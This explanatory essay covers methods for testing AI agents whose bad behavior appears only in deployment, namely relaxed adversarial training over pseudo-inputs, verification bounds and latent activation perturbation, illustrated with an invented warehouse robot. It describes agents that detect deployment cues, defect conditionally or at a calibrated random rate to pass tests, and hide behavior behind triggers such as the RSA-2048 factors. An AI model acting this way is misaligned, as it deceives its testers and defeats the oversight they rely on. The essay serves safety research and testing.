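# Testing an AI agent through its internal activations or relaxed inputs when realistic test situations cannot be built

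## Why some test situations cannot be built

Developers test a robot, a driving system or a game-playing program before release by putting it in situations they create, most of them simulated, and watching what it does. The results carry over to real use only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as outside them. An agent that can tell the two apart may pass every test and do harm later, and it may be impossible to build the situation that would reveal the problem. AI safety researchers have proposed two ways to test such agents. One is to search over something easier to handle than realistic situations, such as descriptions of them. The other is to change the agent's internal state directly. Both extend adversarial training, in which an adversary (a second program or a team of people) looks for inputs that make an agent misbehave, and the developers then train the agent on those inputs.

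### The parts of an agent

An observation is the input an agent receives at one moment, such as a camera image, a laser scan, its wheel speed or a game screen. The policy is the trained network that maps observations to actions through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic until the actions score well. To choose an action, the policy computes many intermediate values, called activations. These change with every new observation, even after training ends and the constants are fixed.

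Many policies also have a memory, a set of numbers that they carry from one step to the next. The same camera image can then lead to different actions depending on what came before it. This makes testing harder, because the tester has to reproduce a whole history instead of one image.

A person, a program or another model must also judge whether an action is unacceptable. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that came out of research at OpenAI under the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, counts honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest as acceptable. Christiano sets two conditions for a definition of acceptable behavior. An agent that always meets the definition and performs well on average should be good enough for its makers, and requiring the agent to always meet it should not make a hard task much harder.

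A deployment cue is any feature of the observations that differs between tests and real use and that the policy can detect. Conditional behavior appears only under a certain condition, called its trigger.

### Inputs that testers cannot make

Christiano's best-known example of a trigger is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published for a factoring contest. Suppose an agent behaves well until its observations contain the two factors, and behaves badly from then on. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but no one who has published on factoring can find the pair. So even a tester who knows the agent's rule exactly cannot produce the input that triggers the bad behavior. If somebody publishes the factors one day, the deployed agent may well come across them.

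That day may plausibly come. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor such a number in less than a week, given certain assumptions about the hardware. In late November 2026, a rumor spread that an AI laboratory had already done so. According to Reuters' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), no laboratory had made the claim publicly, outside experts were sceptical, and the German agency had yet to finish its review. Some readers expected a new paper from the AI company Anthropic to contain the break, but the paper did not concern RSA, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported. The example requires only that testers lack the factors during testing and that the agent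 encounters them afterwards. Once the factors are public, anyone can put them in a test, but agents already in use can read them too.

Hubinger generalizes the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. Some of these are worse for the tester than RSA-2048. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so a tester can at least prove that a triggering input exists. If the trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, the tester cannot be sure even of that. (This condition may be moving too: Tom's Hardware lists the Riemann hypothesis among the problems for which OpenAI and Anthropic posted AI-assisted proofs during 2026, none of them verified so far.)

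A trigger can also be as simple as a date. In another of Hubinger's examples, an agent whose training data is full of dates could change its behavior once the year is 2030. A tester can set the clock forward, but the news, prices, software versions and other machines in the building would also have to fit the date, and nobody knows what they will look like. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that if a capable system can foresee a particular opportunity to do harm that testers have not thought of or cannot synthesize, their tests will not establish how the system would act.

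For robots and vehicles, the obstacle is often a more mundane mismatch between the simulation and the real world. A simulator computes camera images from a model of light and lenses, but real images are also affected by electronic noise, dust on the glass and the flicker of cheap lamps. Messages between real components arrive late or out of order. A policy with memory may have been running for six months when the decisive moment comes, so a tester must either run the agent for six months or fabricate its memory to reproduce that moment. Engineers can narrow each of these gaps with better rendering or recordings from the field, but they would have to close every gap the policy can detect, and they do not know in advance which ones those are.

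### Incompetence and wrong goals

A robot that meets wet concrete for the first time might mistake a reflection for an obstacle and swerve into a rack. Christiano calls this a benign failure, however much damage it does, because the robot could not handle the situation. If the robot instead drives flawlessly to a place where nobody sent it, he calls the failure malign, because the system is still competent but is pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

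Inaccuracy and the pursuit of a wrong goal can be hard to tell apart, as Christiano concedes. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search all available strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is only an inaccuracy, but the search will exploit it very effectively, and the outcome may look just like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

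Malign failures matter more here because they gather in exactly the situations that the tests do not cover. An agent with a goal of its own has a reason to behave well whenever it might be under test, since its makers would otherwise retrain it. Hubinger calls this pattern conditional defection. Ordinary blunders do not depend on whether a tester is present. They cluster in unfamiliar situations, so a tester who tries more situations, and stranger ones, will usually find more of them.

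Two arguments offer testers some hope of detecting malign failures. Christiano argues that training makes a part of a network competent only if that part does something during training. A skillful failure must therefore use parts of the network that already run in ordinary situations, and in some sense the policy must already be checking for the condition that would trigger the failure. His argument allows networks to generalize to new situations, but the skill they use there must have come from training. If he is right, the policy's internals contain evidence that cannot be seen in its test behavior. The Alignment Research Center also argues that large-scale harm takes a long series of well-chosen actions, so a system that sometimes chooses to cause it will do so far more often than one that could only cause it by accident. This second argument is weaker for simple machines, because a robot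 can leave its route with one wrong turn, and a harmless robot with a poor map might make the same turn.

The tester faces the same difficulty even when the agent is not scheming. A policy can come to depend on a deployment cue by accident because nothing in its training penalized that dependence.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent has taken n test steps without an unacceptable action, and its developers plan to run it for m steps in deployment. Hubinger calculates how much this record should reassure them, assuming that every step in testing and deployment is an independent draw from the same distribution of situations.

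Let p be the chance that the agent acts acceptably at any one step. Before testing, treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A run of n clean steps shifts the weight toward values near 1, and the probability density of p becomes (n + 1)pⁿ. For a given p, the next m steps all go well with probability pᵐ. The average of pᵐ over that density is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which leaves the chance of at least one failure in deployment at

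m/(n + m + 1).

With 10,000 clean test steps and 100 steps of real use, the risk is 100/10,101, or about 1%. It rises to 50% if the agent runs for 10,000 steps, and to 99% for a million. Keeping the risk at 1% over a million steps would take about 99 million clean test steps. As Hubinger notes, the uniform prior is pessimistic, and developers with independent reasons to think failures are rare may start from a less pessimistic one. If a single failure can be repaired and lasting damage takes d separate failures, the risk of lasting damage is roughly the original risk raised to the power d, so a 1% risk becomes about 1 in 10,000 when d is 2.

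The result changes surprisingly little for an agent that wants to defect but cannot tell tests from real use. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, rarely enough to get through the tests. If it behaves with probability p at each step, its chance of behaving for n steps and then defecting at least once in the next m is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), which is largest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). An agent that uses this rate and survives the tests has a chance of m/(n + m) of defecting in deployment, almost exactly the figure above. That chance still rises with the length of deployment. As the Alignment Research Center points out, a system typically spends far more time in use than in training, so a constant and very small rate of defection may be enough.

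A deployment cue invalidates the calculation because the agent can now have two failure rates, p in tests and q in deployment, which need not be close. A clean test record is equally probable whatever the value of q, so it provides no evidence about q. With a uniform prior on q, independent of p, the chance of at least one failure in m steps of deployment is m/(m + 1), the earlier formula with n set to zero. For 100 steps, that is 99%, whether the agent has passed ten thousand tests or ten million. This figure reflects only the prior and is not a forecast. Developers may have good reasons to believe that q is close to p, but those reasons must come from something other than the test record.

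### A warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot carries goods through a warehouse along routes that a central computer assigns. Its makers train and test it in a simulator. The warehouse has not opened yet, so they have no recordings from its floor to replay.

Somewhere in its network the robot computes a number d, which measures how real the noise in the camera image looks. Images from the simulator never push d above 0.6. Images from the actual floor give 0.95. One hidden unit, meaning one of the activations between input and output, then computes

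h = max(0, d − 0.8).

Units of this form, which stay at zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise linearly, are very common in neural networks. The robot leaves its assigned route whenever 10h − 1 is positive.

In the simulator, d never exceeds 0.6. At that value, d − 0.8 is −0.2, so h is 0, the output is −1, and the robot keeps to its route. On the floor, h is 0.15, so the output is 10 × 0.15 − 1 = +0.5, and the robot drives off.

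The testers get no warning of this. If they improve their simulator until d rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the output stays at −1, so the tests don't show even a trend. The output begins to move only when d passes 0.8, and it turns positive only above 0.9. After 10,000 clean steps in the simulator, the formula for identical distributions would put the risk of the robot leaving its route in its first 100 steps on the floor at about 1%, but the robot leaves it at the first step. Every run in this simulator is therefore a miss, meaning that it fails to produce bad behavior that would occur in deployment.

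A real policy would be harder to interpret because its equivalent of d might be spread over hundreds of unlabeled activations, and its developers would not know that there was a threshold to look for.

The testers can still work around the problem in two ways. They cannot render an image for which d is 0.95, but they can describe one, for instance as "any image from a working warehouse floor". Such a description is a pseudo-input, a stand-in for a concrete observation. Relaxed search looks for failures among pseudo-inputs, or in another space that is larger or easier to search than the space of realistic observations. Activation perturbation does not need the missing image. The testers keep the simulator running and change the policy's activations directly, in this case by raising h. Both methods go beyond the situations the testers know to be possible, so both may lead to false alarms, which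 are bad behaviors that no situation in deployment would produce.

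## Searching over descriptions instead of observations

An adversary searching for inputs that make an agent fail may miss some, however long it searches. Paul Christiano illustrated the scale of the problem in 2018 by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The twentieth would then take about 12 days and the thirtieth about 34 years, and an agent in use will meet far more situations than any search can cover. One way Christiano considered to make the adversary's job easier is to let it describe a situation in which the agent would fail, instead of producing the observation itself.

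An example from his own writing shows why a description can succeed where an observation cannot. An agent predicts whether its current input could have appeared during training, and behaves badly only if the input definitely could not have. If its predictions are accurate, the agent behaves well on every observation the adversary feeds it in training, because any such observation can appear there. Even an adversary that knows the rule can't build an observation that triggers the bad behavior. It can still describe "an input that could not appear during training" and leave a judge to work out what the agent would do with such an input.

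### Which descriptions to allow

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger quotes two conditions that Christiano sets on pseudo-inputs. It must be "easy enough" for an agent never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and if an agent does behave unacceptably on one, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

These conditions are in tension. If every description had to pick out one concrete observation, a good agent could pass, but the adversary would again have to factor RSA-2048. Without any restriction, the adversary could name "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". No agent could pass that test, because the description includes the bad behavior. Christiano rules out this description and allows those of the form "an input that contains X".

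For the warehouse robot, "any image from a working warehouse floor" is a fair description, because a robot without the hidden threshold keeps to its route on all such images. "Any image that makes the robot leave its route" is unfair, because a judge who accepts the description has to answer that the robot leaves its route, even if the robot is good and no such image exists. Requiring the permitted form of words does little to prevent this, since "an image that contains a pattern that makes the robot leave its route" fits that form. Somebody has to check the content of each description, and Hubinger doubts that such a restriction would be natural to implement once descriptions are very general.

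### Verification as a search through a larger set

Verification is the attempt to prove that no input makes a system behave badly. Christiano treats it as another way of relaxing the adversary's task, which is to find one input that does. The crudest proof would list every possible input and check that the system behaves well on each. That list would be impossibly long, since even a black-and-white image of 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. A verifier can use a much shorter proof by allowing the adversary more attacks than are possible in reality.

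A larger set can be easier to check than a smaller set inside it. For example, it is easier to prove that nothing in a closed box rises above a certain height than to prove it directly for a crumpled sheet of paper inside the box, because only the height of the lid has to be checked. If the larger set contains every real input and no failure exists anywhere in it, then no real input causes a failure. But a failure in the larger set does not prove that a real input causes one, because it may lie in a part of the set that contains no real inputs, just as the lid may be higher than any point of the paper.

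*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) applies this reasoning to image classifiers. Wong and Kolter start with one image and allow an attacker to change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The exact set of final activations that these changes can produce has an irregular shape, and searching it takes a great deal of computation. They therefore enclose it in a convex set, which has no dents and is much easier to search for its worst point.

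They build the enclosure one hidden unit at a time. A unit computes z = max(0, ẑ), where ẑ is a weighted sum of earlier activations. Suppose ẑ can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. On a graph, the true pairs of ẑ and z form a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. Wong and Kolter allow every point in the triangle between the bent line and the straight line that joins its two ends:

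z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, and z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

If l and u have the same sign, the line has no bend and the enclosure adds nothing.

A small invented network shows how this produces false alarms. Two hidden units both compute max(0, x) from the same number x, which lies between −1 and 1. The robot leaves its route if the first unit exceeds the second by more than 0.2, which can never happen because the two are always equal. But in the relaxed version, each unit may take any value from 0 to 0.5 when x is 0. The search can set the first to 0.5 and the second to 0, and report a failure that no observation would produce. Wong and Kolter describe the same danger in larger networks. If the bounds l and u are too loose, the adversary can choose activations in later layers that correspond to no actual input.

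Their experiments show roughly how large the gap can be. They compared ordinarily trained networks with networks they had trained to keep the worst case inside the enclosure low.

| Task and training | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under the strongest attack tried | Proven upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
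| Human activity recognition, ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| Human activity recognition, robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

The attacks found real failures, so the true worst-case error lies between the last two columns. For the ordinary digit network, that leaves about 18% of the test images undecided, because either an attack exists that nobody found or the enclosure is too loose. For the robust network, less than 2% remain undecided. The method works on any network built from such units, but Wong and Kolter found that the limits were by far the tightest when they had trained the network for the purpose. A tester who receives a finished policy may therefore learn very little from them. Training the robust digit network also took between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as training an ordinary one.

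The size of the region matters as much as the tightness of the enclosure. Camera noise changes each pixel only slightly, so a region around a simulated image could include its noisy counterpart from the warehouse floor. The bound would then show that the robot might leave its route, even though the testers did not know about activation d, which measures noise. The proof does not cover dust on the lens, unfamiliar goods or a memory that the robot has built up over six months, because these are not small changes to a simulated image. Wong and Kolter similarly note that their limits do not cover attacks that use specially made glasses or simple rotations.

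Research on agents has often covered only the same small regions around known inputs. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained policies for Atari games, the simulated bodies of the MuJoCo benchmark and the ProcGen games to withstand input changes of bounded size. Their agents consistently outperformed earlier methods under attacks of varying strength. This training helps protect against sensor interference, but a tester cannot use it to determine how the policy acts in a place that looks unlike any in training.

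A verifier also needs a precise specification of bad behavior, and Christiano thinks the lack of one looks at first like the more serious obstacle. The right answer for a digit classifier is a label, but nobody can write down a formula that covers every catastrophe for a capable agent. He suggests starting with an outside judge who can recognize a catastrophe in a concrete case, then extending the judge's task to the adversary's larger set. The judge must then say how an agent would behave on a whole class of inputs, most of which nobody has seen.

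### Hubinger's formula

Hubinger assigns this task to an amplified copy of the model under test. In the simplest case, amplification means that a person answers a question and can consult the model many times along the way. The amplified system should have at least as much information as the model alone. In Hubinger's first version, the system names a pseudo-input on which the model is especially likely to recommend something unacceptable. It then judges whether the model is unacceptable on that pseudo-input, and training penalizes the model if the answer is yes.

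A yes-or-no answer treats a situation that will arise every day like one that will almost certainly never arise. Hubinger therefore replaces it in 2019 with an estimate of probability. Let x be an input that the agent receives in deployment, and let C mean that the agent behaves unacceptably on it. A pseudo-input is now a predicate α, a condition that each x either meets or fails. The formula is

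P(C) ≈ the maximum over all α of P(α) × P(C given α).

Suppose a ceiling lamp flickers in 1% of the warehouse robot's images, and the robot leaves its route on 30% of those. The product is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Suppose also that another robot is in view in 50% of the images, and the warehouse robot leaves its route on 0.1% of those, which gives 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. The adversary chooses the flickering lamp because its product is larger, even though it is rarer. The estimated risk is therefore 0.003 per image. If images were independent, the robot would have about a 95% chance of leaving its route at least once in 1,000 images.

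Weighting by probability also deals with unfair descriptions. "Any image that makes the robot leave its route" has a probability of zero if the robot is good, so its product is zero and the robot passes. If the probabilities are right, testers don't need a list of forbidden descriptions.

Each product is the probability that α holds and the agent misbehaves, which cannot exceed the probability that the agent misbehaves. Every product, including the largest, is therefore a lower bound on the risk. The bound can be far too low. If the lamp and the other robot never appear in the same image, the true risk is at least 0.0035. If 200 conditions each contributed 0.0005 and never overlapped, the risk would be 0.1, but the largest product would still be 0.0005. The adversary can fix this by joining the conditions with "or", provided that the rules allow such long descriptions and it has thought of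 all 200 conditions.

The simplest fix is to use the predicate "any input", which has probability 1, so the product is exactly P(C). Hubinger writes in a footnote that the formula is exact only if the predicate holds precisely when the agent misbehaves, but a reader of the essay pointed out that the predicate only has to cover all the misbehavior. The predicate "any input" meets that condition, but it is nearly useless as a shortcut because P(C) is the number the testers were trying to find. Hubinger acknowledges that all the difficulty then lies in estimating the probability.

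An adversary can still help the estimator by proposing specific descriptions. An engineer can investigate "images with a flickering lamp" but would not know where to start with "all images". Developers can also train the adversary separately by rewarding it for descriptions under which the estimated chance of misbehavior is high. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) focuses on the estimator in its own research plan. It would estimate the frequency of catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

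Both factors in the product raise difficulties. P(α) depends on the robot's behavior as well as the warehouse, since a robot that has left its route sees different aisles from one that has not. A commenter on Hubinger's essay argued more generally that what an agent meets in deployment depends on how its training turned out, which depends on the descriptions the adversary chose. P(C given α) is unusual because it need not involve randomness. How a fixed network responds to a fixed image is a mathematical fact that the estimator does not know. Hubinger suggests reading this probability as the fair price of a bet that pays one dollar if both α and C are true and is refunded if α is false.

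### Why the estimate depends on transparency

The estimator cannot sample a situation that nobody can create. But Hubinger sees some hope of estimating the agent's behavior there, because a condition the agent cannot detect should not affect what it does. For example, if nothing in the robot's observations depends on the weekday, the estimator can ignore the weekday and concentrate on the conditions the network checks for. An amplified copy of the agent should have information about those conditions, since it has all the information the agent has.

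For the proposal to work, a low estimate must be correct. If an agent is dangerous, there must be a description that leads the estimator to rate it as dangerous, and the adversary must be able to find that description without too much trouble. There must also be a useful agent, not too hard to find, that the estimator can confidently classify as safe.

Hubinger makes the search for dangerous agents easier by having the estimator start out highly uncertain and lower its estimate of the risk only if it understands the agent well enough to have detected a problem. The adversary then needs to find only a moderately plausible way for the agent to fail that the known facts about the agent's internals do not rule out. Completing 10,000 clean steps in a simulator would not be enough for the warehouse robot to pass.

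The drawback is that an opaque agent also fails, even if it would never do any harm. Hubinger therefore thinks the most critical condition is that a competitive and transparent agent exists, and sees little chance of the approach working without suitable tools for understanding networks. These tools might inspect a finished network, reward it during training for being easy to inspect, or rely on an architecture that keeps its parts separate. In one of Hubinger's sketches, the network has separate parts for its world model, planning and objective, so the overseer can check the objective directly. No tool known at the time could do this for a capable agent.

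Using a copy of the agent as its own overseer is also risky because a dangerous agent might produce a dangerous overseer. Hubinger proposes having an older version, which the developers already trust, examine the versions that follow it. Suppose an overseer can reliably examine only versions fewer than r training steps after its own. The developers would check within that span, search for the first version that behaves unacceptably, and restart training from just before it. To do this, they must know r or at least stay safely below it.

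### Agents that cannot answer a question

Hubinger's formal setup assumes that the model accepts any question as input, which is not true of a motor policy. The warehouse robot's network takes in camera images and wheel speeds and outputs commands for two motors. It cannot take the question "What would you do if you saw a working warehouse floor?" as input, and motor commands could not express an answer. Testers can run the network as often as they like, but only on images they already have, which is ordinary testing.

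One possible substitute is a learned world model, a second network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. Testers could condition it on a description, let it generate observations and run the policy on them. But a world model learns from recordings, and the warehouse has not opened. If its training images all come from the simulator, its predictions are likely to lack the real camera noise too, and d may never reach 0.9. Recordings from similar warehouses would help if their cameras have the same noise. A world model is probably more useful for estimating P(α), for example how often lamps flicker, than for revealing how the agent responds to something missing from the training recordings.

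Hubinger also considers extracting the world model that an agent has learned. If that model included the agent's beliefs about how training differs from deployment, the developers could use the agent only where it cannot tell the two apart. A motor policy may have no such beliefs, because it can respond to the difference between real and simulated noise without representing that real noise belongs to deployment.

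A separate evaluator does not need the policy's cooperation. Hubinger's most specific suggestion is a theorem prover that derives statements of the form "if α is true, then an input exists on which the agent behaves unacceptably", and searches for an α that is likely to be true. This suits the warehouse robot because the prover could derive that the robot leaves its route whenever d exceeds 0.9 using only the network's constants, without an image or a question in words. The evaluator would then have to estimate how likely it is that some image from the warehouse gives such a value.

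In a real network, the same calculation would run through millions of constants, and the prover might return a condition on several hundred activations that no engineer can translate into a fact about warehouses. Engineers would then have no reliable way to estimate how likely the condition was. A separate evaluator also lacks the main advantage of Hubinger's scheme, because it does not automatically share the agent's knowledge, but it does not inherit the agent's goals either. Hubinger would keep the evaluator from learning to deceive by restricting its input to what its narrow task requires.

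People who inspect the network directly have to work from its constants to a condition that somebody understands. An engineer might notice that d rises with the realism of the noise even among simulated images, and that a later unit has a threshold that none of those images reaches. The natural next description is "any image for which d is above 0.9". This describes a state of the network instead of a scene in the warehouse, so it is easy to state and to check in the policy, but it is much harder to find out whether any real image fits it.

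### Who judges a motor command

A person can often judge a written plan just by reading it, but to judge a wheel command they also need to know the situation. Turning the left wheel at 0.4 meters per second and the right wheel at 0.6 makes the robot curve left, which can follow the route in one aisle and hit a shelf in another. A pseudo-input stands for a whole set of situations, and "any image from a working warehouse floor" is too broad to determine whether turning left is wrong. The adversary would have to add something like "while the assigned route leads straight ahead and nothing blocks it".

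The harm may also come many steps after the command that led to it. A judge can follow the robot's path in a simulator. The simulator may be good enough for this even if its camera images are not, because wheels on a flat floor are easier to simulate than dust and lamplight. However, the robot's later commands depend on the new images it receives as it moves, so the judge can reliably predict where one command takes the robot, but not the whole trip.

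Christiano expects acceptability to be a fairly clear line in many tasks. He argues that a chess program that murders its opponent has crossed it, and that the line does not become harder to understand as the program gets better at chess. This is little help in testing an agent whose only outputs are moves on a board, because it cannot cross that line. Testers would need a narrower standard, such as not losing on purpose, but a deliberately bad move can look exactly like a mistake. For the warehouse robot, they could require it to stay within one meter of its assigned route unless an obstacle or a new instruction requires otherwise. This rule is easy to apply, but a robot that strays because its map is wrong would also break it, and Christiano would count that as a benign failure.

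Developers could instead train a network to judge the robot's movements from examples that people have labeled, but that judge would have weaknesses of its own. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that many alignment proposals will fail because machine learning systems remain exploitable, and cites attacks on game-playing systems that are otherwise superhuman. An adversary that searches for whatever the judge rates worst will tend to find the judge's errors and so raise false alarms. If the developers then train the robot against the judge, the robot may learn movements that the judge wrongly accepts.

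A commenter on Hubinger's essay raised the same concern, that a model trained to satisfy any test of acceptability may only look acceptable, with its remaining bad behavior harder to detect. Hubinger replied that the test has to work only until the model becomes deceptive, so developers face ordinary overfitting rather than a model working against them. This reply doesn't help with a network that is already deceptive. Christiano is more cautious, warning that repeated training against the failures people can understand may leave only those they can't. He advises that a team with doubts about its methods should treat one discovered catastrophe as a near miss and rethink the project.

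### Whether a search can be complete

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted in a comment on Christiano's 2018 essay that an adversary with enough extra information might find every way in which an agent could fail, but he doubted that anyone could know it had found them all. The developers would need a strong argument that no failures remained, and a search that finds none does not provide one. The same objection applies to relaxed search, since the failure may fall under a description that the adversary never considered.

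Hubinger's scheme offers a partial answer, because a search that finds nothing does not by itself lower the estimate. The estimate stays high until the evaluator understands the agent well enough. But Shah's question then applies to the evaluator, because it is unclear how anyone would know that its understanding is complete. Verification could settle that for a specified set of inputs. Shah objected that it would require vastly more queries than training does, and that the ratio would worsen as the environment became more complex. The reply was that verification might add little to the work of training if the required property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. For a warehouse robot, "never exceed walking speed" is easy to satisfy because a limit on the motor commands can guarantee it for every image. A rule such as "never leave the route without a good reason" is not easy to satisfy,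 because whether the robot has a good reason depends on what the images show.

Another objection, from a commenter on Hubinger's essay, is that proposing something is usually much harder than checking it. The adversary has to propose the situation in which an agent would fail, while the agent only has to recognize the situation when it arrives and need not know in advance that it will misbehave. According to the commenter, Hubinger responded by singling out agents that become unacceptable only after they learn more or think for longer. The commenter conceded that if those are set aside, the agent may already have proposed the situation to itself, which leaves less work for an adversary that can see inside it.

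This reply assumes an agent that thinks ahead, and the warehouse robot does not. Its threshold may be an accident of training, and the network did no reasoning about a working warehouse floor before the first image arrived. But the network's constants already contain the test for that image, so an adversary that can read them can copy the condition d > 0.9 instead of proposing the situation from scratch. The commenter's objection is stronger against a policy that responds to a new scene through many small computations, none of which amounts to a test for that scene, so the adversary has no condition to copy.

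## The case for changing a policy's activations directly

Suppose an engineer has read the condition d > 0.9 from the warehouse robot's constants but still has no image that meets it. Because the robot's network runs on the engineer's computer, they can overwrite any number in it. They could keep feeding it simulated images, set d to 0.95 by hand and watch where the robot goes. Activation perturbation extends this to the usual case, in which the testers do not know which number to change and have to search for it.

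### From Christiano's suggestion to Jermyn's Surgeon

In 2018 Christiano listed several ways to make the adversary's job easier, including letting it control part of the model's internal computation instead of only the inputs. He also briefly noted the main difficulty, which is that the adversary needs enough power to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but not so much that it can trivially make any model fail.

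Hubinger developed the search over descriptions instead. Still, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists a way to know what a model would do when nobody can build the input, as in the RSA-2048 case, among the tools his plan would need. Changing the activations is an experimental way to find out.

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes a procedure in which an adversary, the Surgeon, modifies the activations of the model under test, the Agent. After the Agent processes an observation, the Surgeon, which has access to the Agent's activations and planned output, looks for a modification that makes the Agent do badly, such as adding 5 to one activation. Jermyn imagines the Surgeon as something close to a fuzzer, a simple program that feeds software random or malformed data to find crashes, but one that can write into the software's memory. He wants the Surgeon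 to be much simpler than the Agent, so that people can understand it and be sure it has no goals of its own.

Suppose an agent defects when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. The Surgeon only has to find the activations through which the solution would trigger defection, which it can do without solving the problem.

Researchers working on image classifiers already used the name "latent adversarial training". Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, further trained classifiers under small changes to their inner-layer activations to make them more resistant to altered images. Jermyn instead targeted behavior that no available input triggers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, adopted Jermyn's aim and credited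 Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn. They use changes to activations to stand in for differences between development and deployment that developers cannot foresee, and do not expect an attacker to alter a deployed network's activations.

All of these researchers meant to train the model against the changes they found. The search can also be used only as a test, without changing the policy's constants, and Casper and colleagues suggest a similar use as future work. A commenter on Jermyn's proposal pointed out that training against the Surgeon might make the Agent's internals harder to manipulate without removing the bad behavior, and Jermyn agreed that the training pushes in that direction. Testing alone avoids this pressure, which is a good reason to keep it separate from training, though the pressure could return if developers start choosing between policies by their test results.

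### The test step by step

1. Split the policy at one layer into an early part f and a late part g, so that everything g uses comes from f. On an observation x, the unmodified policy takes the action g(f(x)).
2. Run a test observation x that the testers can build, and record the activations f(x).
3. Choose a set of allowed changes, for example all δ whose size is at most ε.
4. Add one such δ to the activations, compute the action g(f(x) + δ), and have the judge rate how bad that action is in the situation x.
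5. Search the allowed set for the δ with the worst rating, then repeat with other test observations.

If J(x, a) is the judge's rating of action a in situation x, with higher numbers for worse actions, the test computes

the maximum over allowed δ of J(x, g(f(x) + δ)).

The judge's task is easier here than with a pseudo-input. The scene x is a particular simulated aisle with a known map and route, so the judge can determine whether turning left is wrong.

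The usual search follows the gradient, which gives how fast the rating changes as each activation changes. The program repeatedly moves the activations a small step in the direction that worsens the rating, and brings δ back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. Jermyn also considers random search, for instance with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes random changes, keeps those that worsen the rating, and occasionally keeps others to avoid getting stuck.

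A human judge provides no gradient and cannot rate a million actions. The program can instead search for changes at an early layer that have a large effect on a later one, so that the judge rates only the results. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search in language models.

### The warehouse robot fails the test

On the best simulated images, d is 0.6, h is 0 and the output is −1, so the robot keeps to its route. Suppose the testers split the network just after h and add δ to it. The output becomes

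10 × (0 + δ) − 1,

which is positive as soon as δ exceeds 0.1. The output rises at a rate of 10 per unit of δ from the very start, so a gradient search immediately moves the right way. At δ = 0.15, the output is +0.5 and the robot drives off. The warehouse floor would have given exactly the same h and the same output. The test has revealed the behavior that 10,000 clean steps in the simulator missed, and it used an ordinary simulated image.

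The result is different if the testers split the network one operation earlier. The number there is d − 0.8, which is −0.2, and the output is

10 × max(0, δ − 0.2) − 1.

Now δ has no effect until it passes 0.2, and the robot leaves its route only above 0.3. The gradient is zero at the starting point, so a search that follows the gradient stalls there and finds no failure, even if the limit on δ is 0.5, which is large enough to cause one.

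Random proposals can get past the flat stretch. If they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, one in five exceeds 0.3. If the layer has 100 activations and each proposal changes one at random, about one proposal in 500 makes the robot leave its route, so a computer would find one in moments. But if the behavior required ten such units to cross their thresholds together, and each proposal changed exactly those ten independently, only about one in ten million would succeed. Commenters on Jermyn's proposal raised the general worry that bad behavior may not vary continuously with the activations.

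A better simulator helps the test even when it doesn't help ordinary testing. When testers make the change before the threshold, raising d from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the δ they need from 0.6 to 0.3.

### Four premises

The robot is an ideal case for the test because it has a hidden threshold. For a trained policy whose internals nobody understands, the argument that the test will reveal behavior that appears only in deployment depends on four premises: the policy represents whether it is deployed, the bad behavior depends on that representation, training has also exercised the parts of the policy needed to carry out the behavior competently, and a bounded change to its activations can imitate the deployed state.

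Part of the claim about representation follows from logic. If a policy with the same memory acts differently on a simulated image x and a real image x′, then f(x) and f(x′) must differ, because otherwise g would return the same action for both. Some trace of the difference therefore exists at every layer where the testers might split the network. But that trace need not be compact or concern deployment as such. The warehouse robot, for example, only measures how realistic the camera noise is. Jermyn weakly suspects that early deception takes a simple form, with a training detector connected to a switch between good and bad behavior. He also considers that the calculations might be in effect encrypted, so that nobody could control the output by changing distant activations. He thinks this is unlikely in models that are not trying to deceive anyone, and he expects the method to fail on a model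 that has already become robustly deceptive.

A policy may also represent a difference without acting on it. The robot might use d only to filter noise from the image, in which case raising d would do little. Christiano gives an example of behavior that does depend on a belief. Aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems, and the humans always solve them faithfully. Looking inside their heads might reveal that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. If the aliens could alter that belief directly, they would not have to stage an escape. But if the humans waited for two signs of safety at once, altering one belief would change nothing, and the aliens would learn less. Likewise, if a robot leaves its route only when the noise is real and the aisle is empty, a search that changes one activation at a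 time in a busy aisle would miss that behavior.

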